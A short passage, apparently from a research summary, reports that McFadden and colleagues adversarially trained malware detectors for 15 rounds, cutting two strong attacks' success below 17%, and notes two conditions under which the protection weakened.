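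McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors on successful attacks, repeating the attack and training for 15 rounds. This brought the success rate of two strong attacks below 17%. The protection weakened when the attacker gained pieces of code that the defender hadn't used in training. It also weakened when the detector later learned from newly labelled apps to keep up with drift, unless each update included attacked versions of the new malware.
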